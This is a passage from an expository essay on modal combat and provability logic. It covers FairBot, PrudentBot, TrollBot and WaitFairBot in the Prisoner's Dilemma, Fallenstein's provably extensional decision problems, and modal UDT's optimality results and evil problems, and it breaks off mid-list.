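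Moving the second test to PA+1 solves the problem for FairBot and for copies of PrudentBot, but not for every reasonable opponent. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA+1 were inconsistent. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so the ordinary PrudentBot cannot confirm that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. Both defect and earn 1. If PrudentBot ran its second test in PA+2, both would cooperate and earn 3.

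Barasz and colleagues note that testing opponents in a much stronger theory lets PrudentBot cooperate with more of them without becoming exploitable. PrudentBot still needs a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it.

### Two agents that always defect

The difference between provable and actual behaviour is clearest for agents that make the same move against everyone. DefectBot has the formula ⊥. Another agent has the formula □⊥, so it cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so both agents defect in every match.

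Suppose DefectBot and the □⊥ agent each play an opponent that cooperates if PA proves that the agent it is playing defects against DefectBot. The opponent's formula is □¬q, which makes it a modal agent of rank 1. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so the opponent cooperates and DefectBot earns 5. To prove that the □⊥ agent defects, PA would have to prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency. PA cannot prove this, so the opponent defects and the □⊥ agent earns 1.

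This does not contradict the theorem that modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, because opponents are behaviourally equivalent only if PA proves that they act alike. PA does not prove that ⊥ and □⊥ are equivalent, since it would then prove its own consistency.

An opponent that searched for proofs in PA+1 would give 5 to both agents. But it would treat a third agent differently. That agent cooperates only if PA+1 is inconsistent. Its formula is □□⊥, and it also defects in every match. The table lists each agent's payoff against opponents that run the same test in different theories.

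| Agent | Opponent uses PA | Opponent uses PA+1 | Opponent uses PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot (⊥) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| □⊥ agent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| □□⊥ agent | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each step up to a stronger theory removes one discrepancy, but the table could always continue with another row. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to every consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list, so no such theory removes every discrepancy.

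FairBot and PrudentBot are in the same position as the □⊥ agent, though they look less contrived than a program that checks whether arithmetic is inconsistent before defecting. Both defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that either does. The opponent that uses PA therefore defects against both, and they each earn 1, while DefectBot earns 5.

A truth that PA cannot prove can also prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot with number K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. With K set to 0, this is FairBot's rule plus the condition that PA is consistent. Two copies of this agent defect against each other, even though the condition is true. A proof in PA that either copy cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so neither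 copy can find a proof that the other cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues state, without a full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They attribute this to the "finite amount of predictive power" of a modal agent.

### Two ways to define "the same action, the same outcome"

Benja Fallenstein's definition of a fair decision problem draws the distinction between truth and provability in GL itself. A decision problem here is a formula with a slot for the agent's action. For two actions and two outcomes, let a mean that the agent takes the first action, and let P(a) mean that it gets the better outcome. With more actions or outcomes, a and P(a) become lists of formulas, and GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. The problem is *provably extensional* if

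GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Under the formula, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, even without a proof that their actions are the same. A provably extensional problem therefore assigns one outcome to each action.

A weaker condition, which resembles the 2014 definition of a behavioural agent, requires that *if GL proves* a ↔ b, then GL also proves P(a) ↔ P(b). Every formula of provability logic satisfies this, by the substitution lemma. Provable extensionality implies the weaker condition, since P(a) ↔ P(b) follows from a ↔ b and (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)) when GL proves both, but the converse fails.

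Fallenstein's counterexample uses the problem P(a) = □a, in which the agent gets the better outcome if PA proves that it takes the first action. Let one agent's action be ⊤ and the other's be ¬□⊥. The first agent takes the action unconditionally and the second takes it if PA is consistent, so both actually take it. For this pair, provable extensionality would require GL to prove

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥)

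The left side is equivalent to ¬□⊥, because ⊤ is always true. PA proves ⊤, so □⊤ is also true, and the right side is equivalent to □¬□⊥. The formula therefore reduces to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means that if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency. This is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. GL proves only true statements, so it does not prove this one, and the problem is not provably extensional.

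The same example works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because □a is FairBot's rule. One agent is CooperateBot and the other cooperates if PA is consistent, so both cooperate in every match. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns 3, and defects against the other agent, which earns 0. A table with one payoff for cooperating with FairBot and one for defecting would therefore be wrong about one of them. FairBot is a modal agent and meets the weaker condition, but it does not set a provably extensional problem.

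A theorem in the comments to *A primer on provability logic* identifies what is missing. GL proves that P(a) and P(b) are equivalent if a ↔ b is true *and* PA proves a ↔ b:

GL ⊢ ((a ↔ b) ∧ □(a ↔ b)) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

This is true of every modal formula P. Provable extensionality drops the assumption □(a ↔ b), and without that assumption the equivalence can fail for formulas with the action inside a box.

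The statements ⊤ and ¬□⊥ differ only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. But the truth of a statement with a box in front depends on all lower worlds, so □⊤ and □¬□⊥ differ at every world from 1 onward. FairBot's actual move therefore depends on what its opponent would do if PA were inconsistent, even though PA is consistent.

The same reasoning applies to every modal agent of rank 0, because its move at each world depends only on the opponent's moves at lower worlds. Provable extensionality assumes only that two opponents agree at the world in question, so they could differ in any way at the lower ones. A rank 0 agent can therefore set a provably extensional problem only if its move doesn't depend on its opponent's moves at all. CooperateBot, DefectBot and the □⊥ agent meet this condition, but FairBot doesn't.

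If every occurrence of the action is outside the modal boxes, the problem is provably extensional, because ordinary logic lets us replace a with b. Such a problem can still include a kind of prediction. In Newcomb's problem, which Barasz and colleagues describe as analogous to the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and another that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box.

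If the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent's program, every agent that takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000. Now suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. An agent that always does so still gets $1,000,000, but an agent that takes only the opaque box if PA is consistent gets nothing.

The version that runs the agent avoids the paradox of the copier and the reverser because the agent does not run the predictor. In Fallenstein's definition, an agent can refer to the problem it faces only inside boxes. This restriction is enough to guarantee a single result, so the problem can respond to the agent's actual move. Modal combat puts boxes on both sides because each player is also the other's decision problem.

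### Unfairness or a limit on prediction?

A critic could say that an opponent is unfair if it gives 5 to DefectBot and 1 to the □⊥ agent, since the two always make the same move. On this view, the payoff depends on how the agents arrive at their moves, much as in Yudkowsky's example of an agent that is paid only if it chooses by alphabetical order.

The comparison with CliqueBot suggests otherwise. CliqueBot defects against its twin even though PA already proves that the two make the same moves, so better information about the twin's behaviour would not change CliqueBot's move. The opponent that treats DefectBot and the □⊥ agent differently would treat them the same if it could use PA+1. This opponent would also give the □⊥ agent the same payoff whatever language the agent's author used.

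FairBot and PrudentBot make the critic's complaint harder to dismiss. The author of the □⊥ agent could delete the pointless condition and submit DefectBot. FairBot's author has no such easy fix, because FairBot defects when its proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that a search in PA fails.

PA proves that WaitFairBot with K set to 0 defects against DefectBot, because cooperating would require PA to be both consistent and inconsistent. The opponent against which FairBot earns 1 therefore cooperates with WaitFairBot, and both earn 3. But the change to FairBot that makes defection against DefectBot provable also prevents PA from proving that WaitFairBot ever cooperates, so WaitFairBot defects against a copy of itself.

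Every modal agent faces this trade-off. It can provably cooperate with some opponents or provably defect against some, but not both. If PA were inconsistent, every boxed statement would be true, so a modal agent would make the same move against everyone. PA can prove this. If PA also proved that the agent cooperates with one opponent and defects against another, PA could prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem unless PA is inconsistent.

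Even so, "unfair" seems the wrong word for an opponent that responds only to what its theory can prove about a program's behaviour. If fairness required treating agents alike whenever their actual moves are the same, FairBot would be unfair, as would every other rank 0 modal agent whose moves depend on its opponent's. It seems more accurate to call such opponents extensional relative to a theory. PA cannot prove that DefectBot and the □⊥ agent behave alike, but PA+1 can, so a claim that an opponent treats like behaviour alike is incomplete unless it names the theory.

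## Can an opponent that ignores source code still punish an agent?

An opponent can ignore how a program is written and still punish it for how it behaves in other matches. Modal agents can do this too, so even a tournament that admits only modal agents has no entrant that does best against every opponent.

### Punishing a program by name

The simplest punisher reads source code. For any program X, Barasz and colleagues describe an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 from this opponent, while any other program gets 3 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. Because X can be any program, no program can get the highest available payoff against every opponent. Luca Anderlini and David Canning reached similar conclusions in the early 1990s about games between abstract computers that can read each other's code.

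The punisher is intensional because it defects against X but cooperates with a differently written program that always makes the same moves as X. By Theorem 4.8, it therefore isn't a modal agent. This leaves open whether some modal agent does best against modal opponents. According to Arbital, such an agent should avoid exploitation, cooperate wherever mutual cooperation is possible, and exploit any opponent that allows it.

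### TrollBot

TrollBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. Its formula is □q, where q again means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot is a modal agent of rank 1. The formula does not contain p, the opponent's move against TrollBot, so that move does not affect what TrollBot does.

| Agent | TrollBot's move | Agent's move | Payoff from TrollBot | Payoff from DefectBot |
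|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | D | D | 1 | 1 |

FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. TrollBot therefore cooperates with FairBot only if PA proves □⊥, which it does not if PA is sound. FairBot then finds no proof that TrollBot cooperates, so both defect. TrollBot also defects against itself, a result Arbital leaves as an exercise, because TrollBot too cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent.

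A program can earn more from TrollBot than CooperateBot's 3. The agent with the formula □¬p does, even though its rule is a perverse reversal of FairBot's. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it.

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so the agent cooperates with DefectBot, and PA proves this too.
2. TrollBot finds that proof and cooperates with the agent.
3. PA proves that TrollBot cooperates. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that TrollBot defects, so the agent defects.

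The agent earns 5 from TrollBot and 0 from DefectBot. No program, modal or not, can earn 5 from TrollBot without earning 0 from DefectBot, because TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. If PA is sound, those programs do cooperate with DefectBot and so earn 0 from it.

Which program earns more therefore depends on how common the two opponents are. In one match against each, the □¬p agent earns 5 in total and DefectBot earns 2. DefectBot earns more only when DefectBots are more than four times as common as TrollBots.

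TrollBot is a modal agent and therefore still a fair opponent. It punishes FairBot for a move that FairBot makes in every programming language.

### Telling any two modal agents apart

TrollBot is an example of a general result. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent, then there is a third modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. They do not give a construction, but we can build one from the row of numbered worlds.

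Suppose that X cooperates with a modal agent W and Y defects against it. Both matches settle eventually, so there is a number n such that X cooperates with W and Y defects against W at every world from n on. Let w mean that the opponent cooperates with W, and write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front. The third agent, Z, has the formula

□(¬□ⁿ⊥ → w)

In words, Z cooperates if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W.

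1. The statement ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false at worlds 0 to n−1 and true from world n on.
2. When Z plays X, w is true from world n on. The statement inside Z's box is then true at every world, so PA proves it and Z cooperates.
3. When Z plays Y, w is false at world n, so the statement inside the box is false there. Z defects at every higher world, and this is its actual move.

If X defects against W and Y cooperates, replacing w with ¬w gives a Z that cooperates with X and defects against Y. Z can therefore be built to punish either agent. A modal agent can be singled out in this way from any agent that makes a different move against at least one modal opponent.

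TrollBot is the case where W is DefectBot and n is 0. PrudentBot's second condition, □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), has the same form, but n is 1 and the approved move is defection.

Modal agents can also recognise their own kind by how an opponent treats third parties. *Modal SAT Self Cooperation* starts with a modal agent that gets the desired results against a finite list of opponents, and modifies it to also cooperate with its own copy. The modified agent cooperates with one obscure program and defects against another. Each program cooperates with everyone if a certain theory is consistent, but one program's theory is slightly stronger. Agents with few boxes in their formulas cannot tell the two programs apart, so treating them differently serves as a password. The modified agent cooperates with opponents that provably show this pattern and otherwise plays as the original did. It resembles CliqueBot, but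 it recognises copies by their behaviour, so it would still cooperate with a copy written in another language.

### JustBot and the limits of behavioural comparison

Barasz and colleagues describe two further obstacles to defining a best modal agent. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot contains a fixed copy of FairBot's source code, whereas FairBot must reconstruct its own code by quining.

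JustBot and FairBot each cooperate with a program Z exactly when PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot, so the two are behaviourally equivalent. Modal agents must therefore treat them alike, and no modal agent can exploit either one. But a program that reads source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating with the exact text of FairBot and defecting against everything else. JustBot finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates. The program defects and earns 5, and JustBot earns 0.

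A ranking of agents based only on matches against modal opponents cannot place FairBot above JustBot, even though FairBot is unexploitable and JustBot isn't. The same is true of any ranking that gives behaviourally equivalent agents the same score. Whether an agent can be exploited depends on both its behaviour and whether opponents can recognise its source code.

### WaitFairBot and slow opponents

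The third obstacle is WaitFairBot, which cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues sketch in a footnote why WaitFairBot with a large enough K defeats any modal agent that defects against DefectBot. The argument is short when stated in terms of worlds.

1. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its move settles, so it defects at every world from some number n on. Choose K to be at least n.
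2. PA+K is inconsistent at worlds 0 to K. WaitFairBot therefore defects against everyone at those worlds, just as DefectBot does.
3. X's move at each world depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds. Up to world K+1, X therefore plays WaitFairBot as it plays DefectBot, and it defects at world K.
4. All the axioms of PA+K are true at world K, so X's defection there rules out a proof in PA+K that X cooperates. WaitFairBot's second condition fails at every world above K.
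5. WaitFairBot therefore defects against X at every world. X defects too, and both earn 1.

CooperateBot earns 3 from every WaitFairBot. If K is known in advance, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) also earns 3 from WaitFairBot, through mutual cooperation, and still defects against DefectBot. But it fails against WaitFairBots with much larger K. However far an agent can check, some WaitFairBot looks like DefectBot for longer.

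TrollBot defects because of a move that the agent makes against another opponent. WaitFairBot cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with it, but it and X fail to reach mutual cooperation because X stops searching for a proof too early. It seems odd to call this failure punishment, though X loses 2 points in both cases.

### Should fairness forbid tests on third parties?

A natural response to TrollBot is to require a fair opponent to consider only the match it is playing. Two agents that provably make the same move against such an opponent would get the same response from it. Modal agents of rank 0 meet this stricter standard because their formulas refer only to the other agent's move against them.

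TrollBot can treat two agents differently even when both provably cooperate with it. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* suggested a variant of JustBot that checks whether its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, rather than with FairBot. PA proves that TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the variant provably cooperates with TrollBot. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with TrollBot, but it earns 3 while the variant earns 0. This is because TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and the variant does not.

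Theorem 4.10 of the 2014 paper gives the drawback of the stricter standard. If a modal agent X of rank 0 provably cooperates with FairBot, it also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. X's formula, φ, has a slot for the opponent's move against X.

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X's move against it is φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. X's move against FairBot is therefore φ(□[X(FairBot)]).
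3. By assumption, PA proves [X(FairBot)]. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □[X(FairBot)], which is therefore provably equivalent to ⊤.
4. By the substitution lemma, φ(□[X(FairBot)]) is provably equivalent to φ(⊤). X's moves against FairBot and CooperateBot are the same, and PA proves that X cooperates with both.

FairBot, unlike CooperateBot, defects against some opponents, but its match with X doesn't show this. PrudentBot detects the difference by testing its opponent against DefectBot. A rule against such third-party tests would exclude PrudentBot as well as TrollBot. Every remaining modal agent that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot would then score 3 against CooperateBot instead of the 5 it could get by defecting.

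The rule would also treat FairBot and JustBot differently. FairBot has rank 0, but JustBot has to consult FairBot as a third party, because a program can provably defect against JustBot while provably cooperating with FairBot. The two are behaviourally equivalent, so a standard of fairness that counted only one of them as fair would not itself be extensional.

A milder rule might allow third-party tests as long as the agent also responds to its opponent's move in the current match, but this rule is easy to get around. It admits PrudentBot, because PrudentBot's formula begins with □p, and excludes TrollBot. It also admits the agent with the formula □p ∧ □q, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates both with it and with DefectBot. That agent is unexploitable and extensional, but it defects against FairBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so FairBot earns 1 and CooperateBot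 earns 3.

This agent rewards nearly the opposite behaviour to PrudentBot, which requires its opponents to *defect* against DefectBot. If the theories involved are sound, no program can provably cooperate with DefectBot and also provably defect against it, so no program can reach mutual cooperation with both agents. To call one agent fair and the other unfair, someone would have to argue that defecting against DefectBot is right. That is plausible, since cooperating with DefectBot just gives up a point, but it is a judgement about good play and doesn't follow from whether an opponent reads source code.

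### Can a better PrudentBot do without DefectBot?

Some writers dislike PrudentBot's test for other reasons. *Yet More Modal Combat* objects that the test relies on a hypothetical world in which someone has replaced PrudentBot's code with DefectBot's. An opponent in that world might notice the anomaly and decide that investigating it matters more than the game. A commenter replied that this doesn't happen in the formal model, where the test only checks how the opponent plays a different match. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, another reader called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked", and several people suggested alternatives.

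*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a bot that uses a weak theory and a strong one. The bot defects if the weak theory proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only the strong theory proves it, and defects if neither does. It is meant to exploit opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove, such as CooperateBot, and to cooperate with those whose cooperation is harder to prove. With PA as the weak theory and PA+1 as the strong one, two copies of the bot cooperate with each other, and the bot scores 5 against CooperateBot.

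With these theories, the bot has rank 0, so by Theorem 4.10 it cannot reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. A commenter pointed out that both defect because FairBot cannot prove that the bot's first search fails.

A FairBot with a sound theory never cooperates with this bot, so changing the FairBot's theory doesn't produce the cooperation with some other FairBots hoped for in the post. If any FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that the bot cooperates. PA can check that proof and so prove that the FairBot cooperates, which makes the bot defect. The FairBot would then have proved something false, which can't happen if its theory is sound.

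The reader who disliked the DefectBot test proposed SharkBot, which adds a condition to the Payorian FairBot's rule for cooperating: it must be possible that the opponent would defect if SharkBot provably defected. FairBot defects against SharkBot because PA never proves that SharkBot cooperates, though the reader expected SharkBot to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. In this logic, "possible" means that PA does not prove the opposite. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so SharkBot's extra condition is false at world 0, which prevents PA from proving that SharkBot cooperates.

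The post's author suggested a "Payorian PrudentBot" that considers two hypothetical situations. With a for its own cooperation and p for the opponent's, the rule is

a ↔ □(□a → p) ∧ □(□¬a → ¬p)

The agent cooperates if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate given a proof that the agent cooperates, and that the opponent would defect given a proof that the agent defects. The formula mentions the agent's own move, but by Theorem 4.6 the agent still has rank 0.

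Against FairBot, p is □a. The first condition becomes □(□a → □a), which is always true. The second becomes □(□¬a → ¬□a), which means that PA proves that PA does not prove both a and ¬a. This would require PA to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do, so the condition fails and both agents defect. The author later wrote that this difficulty "seems fatal" for the proposal.

PrudentBot avoids a similar problem by assuming that PA is consistent when it runs its second test. The same repair here changes the second condition to □(¬□⊥ → (□¬a → ¬p)). This restores cooperation with FairBot, but by Theorem 4.10 the new agent must then cooperate with CooperateBot too, so it is no longer prudent. A world-by-world calculation confirms this. At world 0 the agent cooperates because every boxed statement is true there. No later world then has a proof that the agent defects, so the second condition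 never fails.

Two other suggestions fall outside the theorem:

- A commenter proposed testing whether the opponent "doesn't cooperate with every bot", with no special role for DefectBot. This refers to all agents at once, and modal formulas cannot do that. It also still depends on how the opponent plays against others, so it makes the third-party test less arbitrary without removing it. Barasz and colleagues list agents with such general conditions as an open problem. Their example is an agent that cooperates if some theory proves that its opponent is unexploitable and cooperates with it.
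- The same commenter also proposed comparing the lengths of proofs. The agent would cooperate once it found a proof that this leads to mutual cooperation, unless a somewhat longer search turned up a proof that it could defect and still receive cooperation. Provability logic ignores proof length, so Theorem 4.10 does not rule this out. The commenter had not checked the idea carefully. Proof length can also depend on how a program is written, so such an agent might lose the indifference to source code that modal agents have.

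Rank 0 does not guarantee good treatment from PrudentBot either. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether FairBot is the only rank 0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A commenter answered that it is if boxes aren't nested, but that the formula □□p gives a different agent with both properties. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent. The agent does defect against DefectBot, as PrudentBot's third-party test requires, but PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to confirm this. The agent therefore loses 2 points.

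### Would anyone meet a TrollBot?

Barasz and colleagues argue that TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they don't propose a rule against TrollBot. They say the agents one might meet in practice either ignore predictions about others, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, or depend on them in a meaningful way, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" against such opponents but leave open whether this reasoning can be formalized.

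A formal definition of an unnatural opponent would need more than a preference for simple programs. TrollBot's formula, □q, is shorter than PrudentBot's, and DefectBot is the only third agent either formula refers to. TrollBot seems unnatural because nobody has an obvious reason to reward cooperation with DefectBot, but provability logic does not represent people's reasons for writing programs. In a tournament where one author submits several programs, an entry that rewards the author's other entries would have an obvious purpose.

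The 2014 paper leaves open whether a useful definition of optimality exists for modal agents. LaVictoire later became more pessimistic, writing in a comment on Arbital's entry that the evidence pointed away from "any deeply useful form of optimality" in modal combat. By then he had moved most of his decision theory work to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, because they allow things that provability logic does not. He still thought modal combat was useful for illustrating a few basic concepts, but no longer considered it an essential part of MIRI's research.

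## Does extensionality ensure that some agent can do best?

TrollBot can penalise a program for its move against DefectBot because the program has other matches to play. A single agent with only one decision to make can't be penalised this way, and the results for it are more positive. In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional decision problem, some version of a proof-searching agent gets the best outcome available. However, the right version depends on the problem, and the theorem doesn't cover opponents like FairBot, which try to predict the agent.

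### An agent that searches for proofs about its own actions

A *modal decision problem* is a formula with a slot for the agent's action, the kind Fallenstein used to define extensionality. It represents the agent's surroundings, called the universe, with outcomes ordered from best to worst. A *modal decision theory* is an agent with a slot for the universe's outcomes, which may appear only inside boxes. The agent can therefore prove things about the universe but cannot run it, because if each ran the other there would be an infinite regress.

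Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, judges an action by what follows from the fact that the agent's program returns it. This includes the effects of other people's predictions about the program. Slepnev wrote a version for provability logic, called *modal UDT*, which works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in a fixed order, looking for a proof in PA that taking the action implies this outcome. Take the first action that has such a proof.
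2. If no action has one, do the same for the next-best outcome, and continue down to the worst.
3. If there are no proofs at all, take a default action.

Like the version of FairBot that searches through all proofs, modal UDT is an idealisation that no ordinary program could carry out.

Newcomb's problem shows how the search works when the predictor runs the agent's program. The four conceivable outcomes are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. PA proves that taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000, so modal UDT takes that box unless an earlier search succeeds.

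An earlier search could succeed only by finding a proof of a statement such as "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000." This statement is true of any agent that doesn't take both boxes, because its "if" part is false. But if modal UDT found a proof of it, it would take both boxes and get $1,000, so PA would have proved something false. The same reasoning rules out a proof that taking one box yields $1,001,000. If PA is sound, modal UDT therefore takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

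### Evil problems

Drnickbone argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem that a simple alternative handles well. Fallenstein formalised Drnickbone's notion of fairness and turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. The problem is "evil" towards one particular theory, which we call the victim.

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, left or right. The problem works out which button the victim would press when facing this same problem. An agent that presses the other button gets $10, and an agent that presses the same button gets nothing. Let a mean that the agent presses left, and b that the victim does. The agent gets $10 if

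¬(a ↔ b)

The fixed point theorem gives a variable-free formula for b, even though b describes the victim's action in a problem that contains b. The theorem applies because the victim's formulas mention outcomes only inside boxes. The agent's action a appears outside all boxes, which makes the problem provably extensional. One button pays $10 and the other pays nothing, no matter which agent presses it.

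The victim always presses the button that pays nothing. An agent that always presses the other button gets $10 without any reasoning. Yet the problem doesn't react to source code the way CliqueBot does. Rewriting the victim in another language doesn't change its payoff, and an unrelated agent that presses the same button also gets nothing.

If the victim is modal UDT and it considers the left button first, we can work out what it does.

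1. PA proves that the victim gets nothing on its own evil problem. A proof that pressing left yields $10 would therefore give a proof that the victim doesn't press left. But the victim would respond to the first proof by pressing left, so a sound PA contains no such proof.
2. The same is true for the right button, so the search for $10 fails.
3. PA does prove that pressing left yields nothing, since the victim gets nothing whatever it does. The victim finds this proof and presses left.
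4. The right button therefore pays $10.

PA cannot prove the conclusion, because the argument depends on proof searches that fail. In the row of worlds, the victim presses left at every world except world 1, so PA+2 is the first theory in the sequence that proves it presses left. A version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2 presses right and gets $10. That version has an evil problem of its own, which a version using PA+4 can solve, and so on.

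Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper, replied that an evil problem relies on "a computational trick". A rival that deliberately beats the victim has to work out what the victim does and then do something else, so it must think for longer. It would be no surprise if an agent with 11 years to think did better than one with ten. Christiano argued that the victim could do just as well if it learned what its rival was going to do, so he attributed the rival's advantage to better information rather than better judgement.

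The PA+2 calculation supports this reply, since modal UDT needs only a stronger theory to find the right button. But a variant of Newcomb's problem that Christiano mentioned in the same exchange is harder to explain as a lack of information. The predictor fills the opaque box for any player if a UDT agent would take only that box after learning that a rival takes both. The UDT agent takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000, while the rival takes both and gets $1,001,000. The UDT agent already has the relevant information about its rival, but it can't profit by copying the rival because the opaque box would then be empty.

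Christiano also suggested that an agent could escape an evil problem by choosing at random, as long as the problem can't observe the choice. Drnickbone's original argument had already addressed this, since the problem can offer three or more options and reward the one the victim is least likely to choose. With three options, the victim gets the reward at most a third of the time, whereas an agent that always chooses that option gets it every time.

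It is also debatable whether the victim has made a mistake. A different agent that pressed the other button in its place would earn $10. But if the victim itself pressed the other button, the payoffs would change to match, and it would still earn nothing. Fallenstein calls the first comparison a physical counterfactual and the second a logical one. The optimality theorem uses the physical comparison, so an agent does best only if no other agent in its place would do better. Fallenstein chose it because it was easier to analyse, though the logical comparison seemed closer to what matters.

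### A true axiom for every extensional problem

Evil problems show that no single modal decision theory does best on every provably extensional problem. But Fallenstein proved that for each such problem P, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get on P if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

Provability logic can still express a proof search that uses the extra axiom φ. PA with this axiom proves a statement ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, which is written □(φ → ψ).

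Fallenstein chooses φ to be a complete list of each action's outcome. In the two-button problem with modal UDT as the victim, φ would be "an agent that always presses left gets nothing, and an agent that always presses right gets $10".

1. P is provably extensional, so all agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The best achievable outcome is therefore the best one on the list. Call it the top outcome, and let i be an action that leads to it.
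2. If modal UDT takes action i, it does the same as an agent that always takes action i. By extensionality, it gets the same outcome.
3. PA can verify line 2, and φ adds the information that an agent that always takes action i gets the top outcome. The stronger theory therefore proves "if I take action i, I get the top outcome".
4. The search stops at this proof unless it has already stopped at an earlier one.
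5. Any earlier proof also concerns an outcome at least as good as the top one. The axioms are all true, so modal UDT really gets the outcome that the proof promises. No agent can do better than the top outcome, so this is what it gets.

Line 2 fails without extensionality, because an agent that reaches action i through a long search might get a different outcome from one that always takes it. Line 5 is why the extra axiom has to be true, because a false axiom could "prove" that a bad action leads to a very good outcome, and modal UDT would then take that action.

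The theorem adapts a result about proofs of limited length that Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had proved earlier in 2014, during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. They hadn't expected an optimality result so quickly.

One objection is that φ simply gives modal UDT the answer. Christiano suggested a stronger version of the result that partly meets this objection, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Let T be any rival modal decision theory. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as T if modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which action T takes and what outcome T gets. By extensionality, modal UDT can then prove that the same action would bring it the same outcome, so it takes that action unless it has already found one at least as good. This makes precise Christiano's claim that an agent that does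 badly on an evil problem lacks only information about its rival.

A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a further simplification by Fallenstein and Herreshoff, which removes the need for an axiom about the particular problem. Searching for proofs in PA+n is enough, for a large enough n. By the settling property of modal formulas, Fallenstein's list φ, which contains no variables, has the same truth value at every world from some number n on. Since φ is true, it holds at all of those worlds, so PA+n proves φ and the proof of the optimality theorem works as before. The settling property had circulated as an unpublished folk theorem, but the logician George Boolos had already proved it in print.

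Any number above n also works, so a single sequence of theories eventually handles each provably extensional problem. But no single n works for every problem, because modal UDT with PA+n fails on its own evil problem. This resembles the case of the □⊥ agents, where each stronger theory removed one discrepancy and left others.

### Running an agent and predicting it

LaVictoire observed that the theorem covers games that are "truly one-player", in which the universe depends on the agent only by running it. If the universe also uses proofs to predict the agent, the theorem does not apply, and modal UDT can do badly.

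This happens in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone.

1. Suppose PA proves that modal UDT takes only the opaque box. Then PA also proves "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000", because it refutes the "if" part.
2. Modal UDT looks for proofs about $1,001,000 before any other amount. It could stop at a proof that taking one box yields this sum only if PA were inconsistent, since that choice never yields it. So modal UDT finds the proof about both boxes and takes both.
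3. PA has then proved something false, so there can be no proof that modal UDT takes only the opaque box.

The predictor leaves the box empty, and modal UDT gets at most $1,000. An agent that always takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000. Stronger true axioms don't help modal UDT here, because any proof in PA is also a proof in the stronger theory, so the same three steps apply.

LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a pair of problems that no modal decision theory can handle, so this is not a peculiarity of modal UDT. In both problems, the agent either takes an action a or doesn't, and there is one good outcome and one bad outcome.

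- Universe 1 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent does a.
- Universe 2 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent does not do a.

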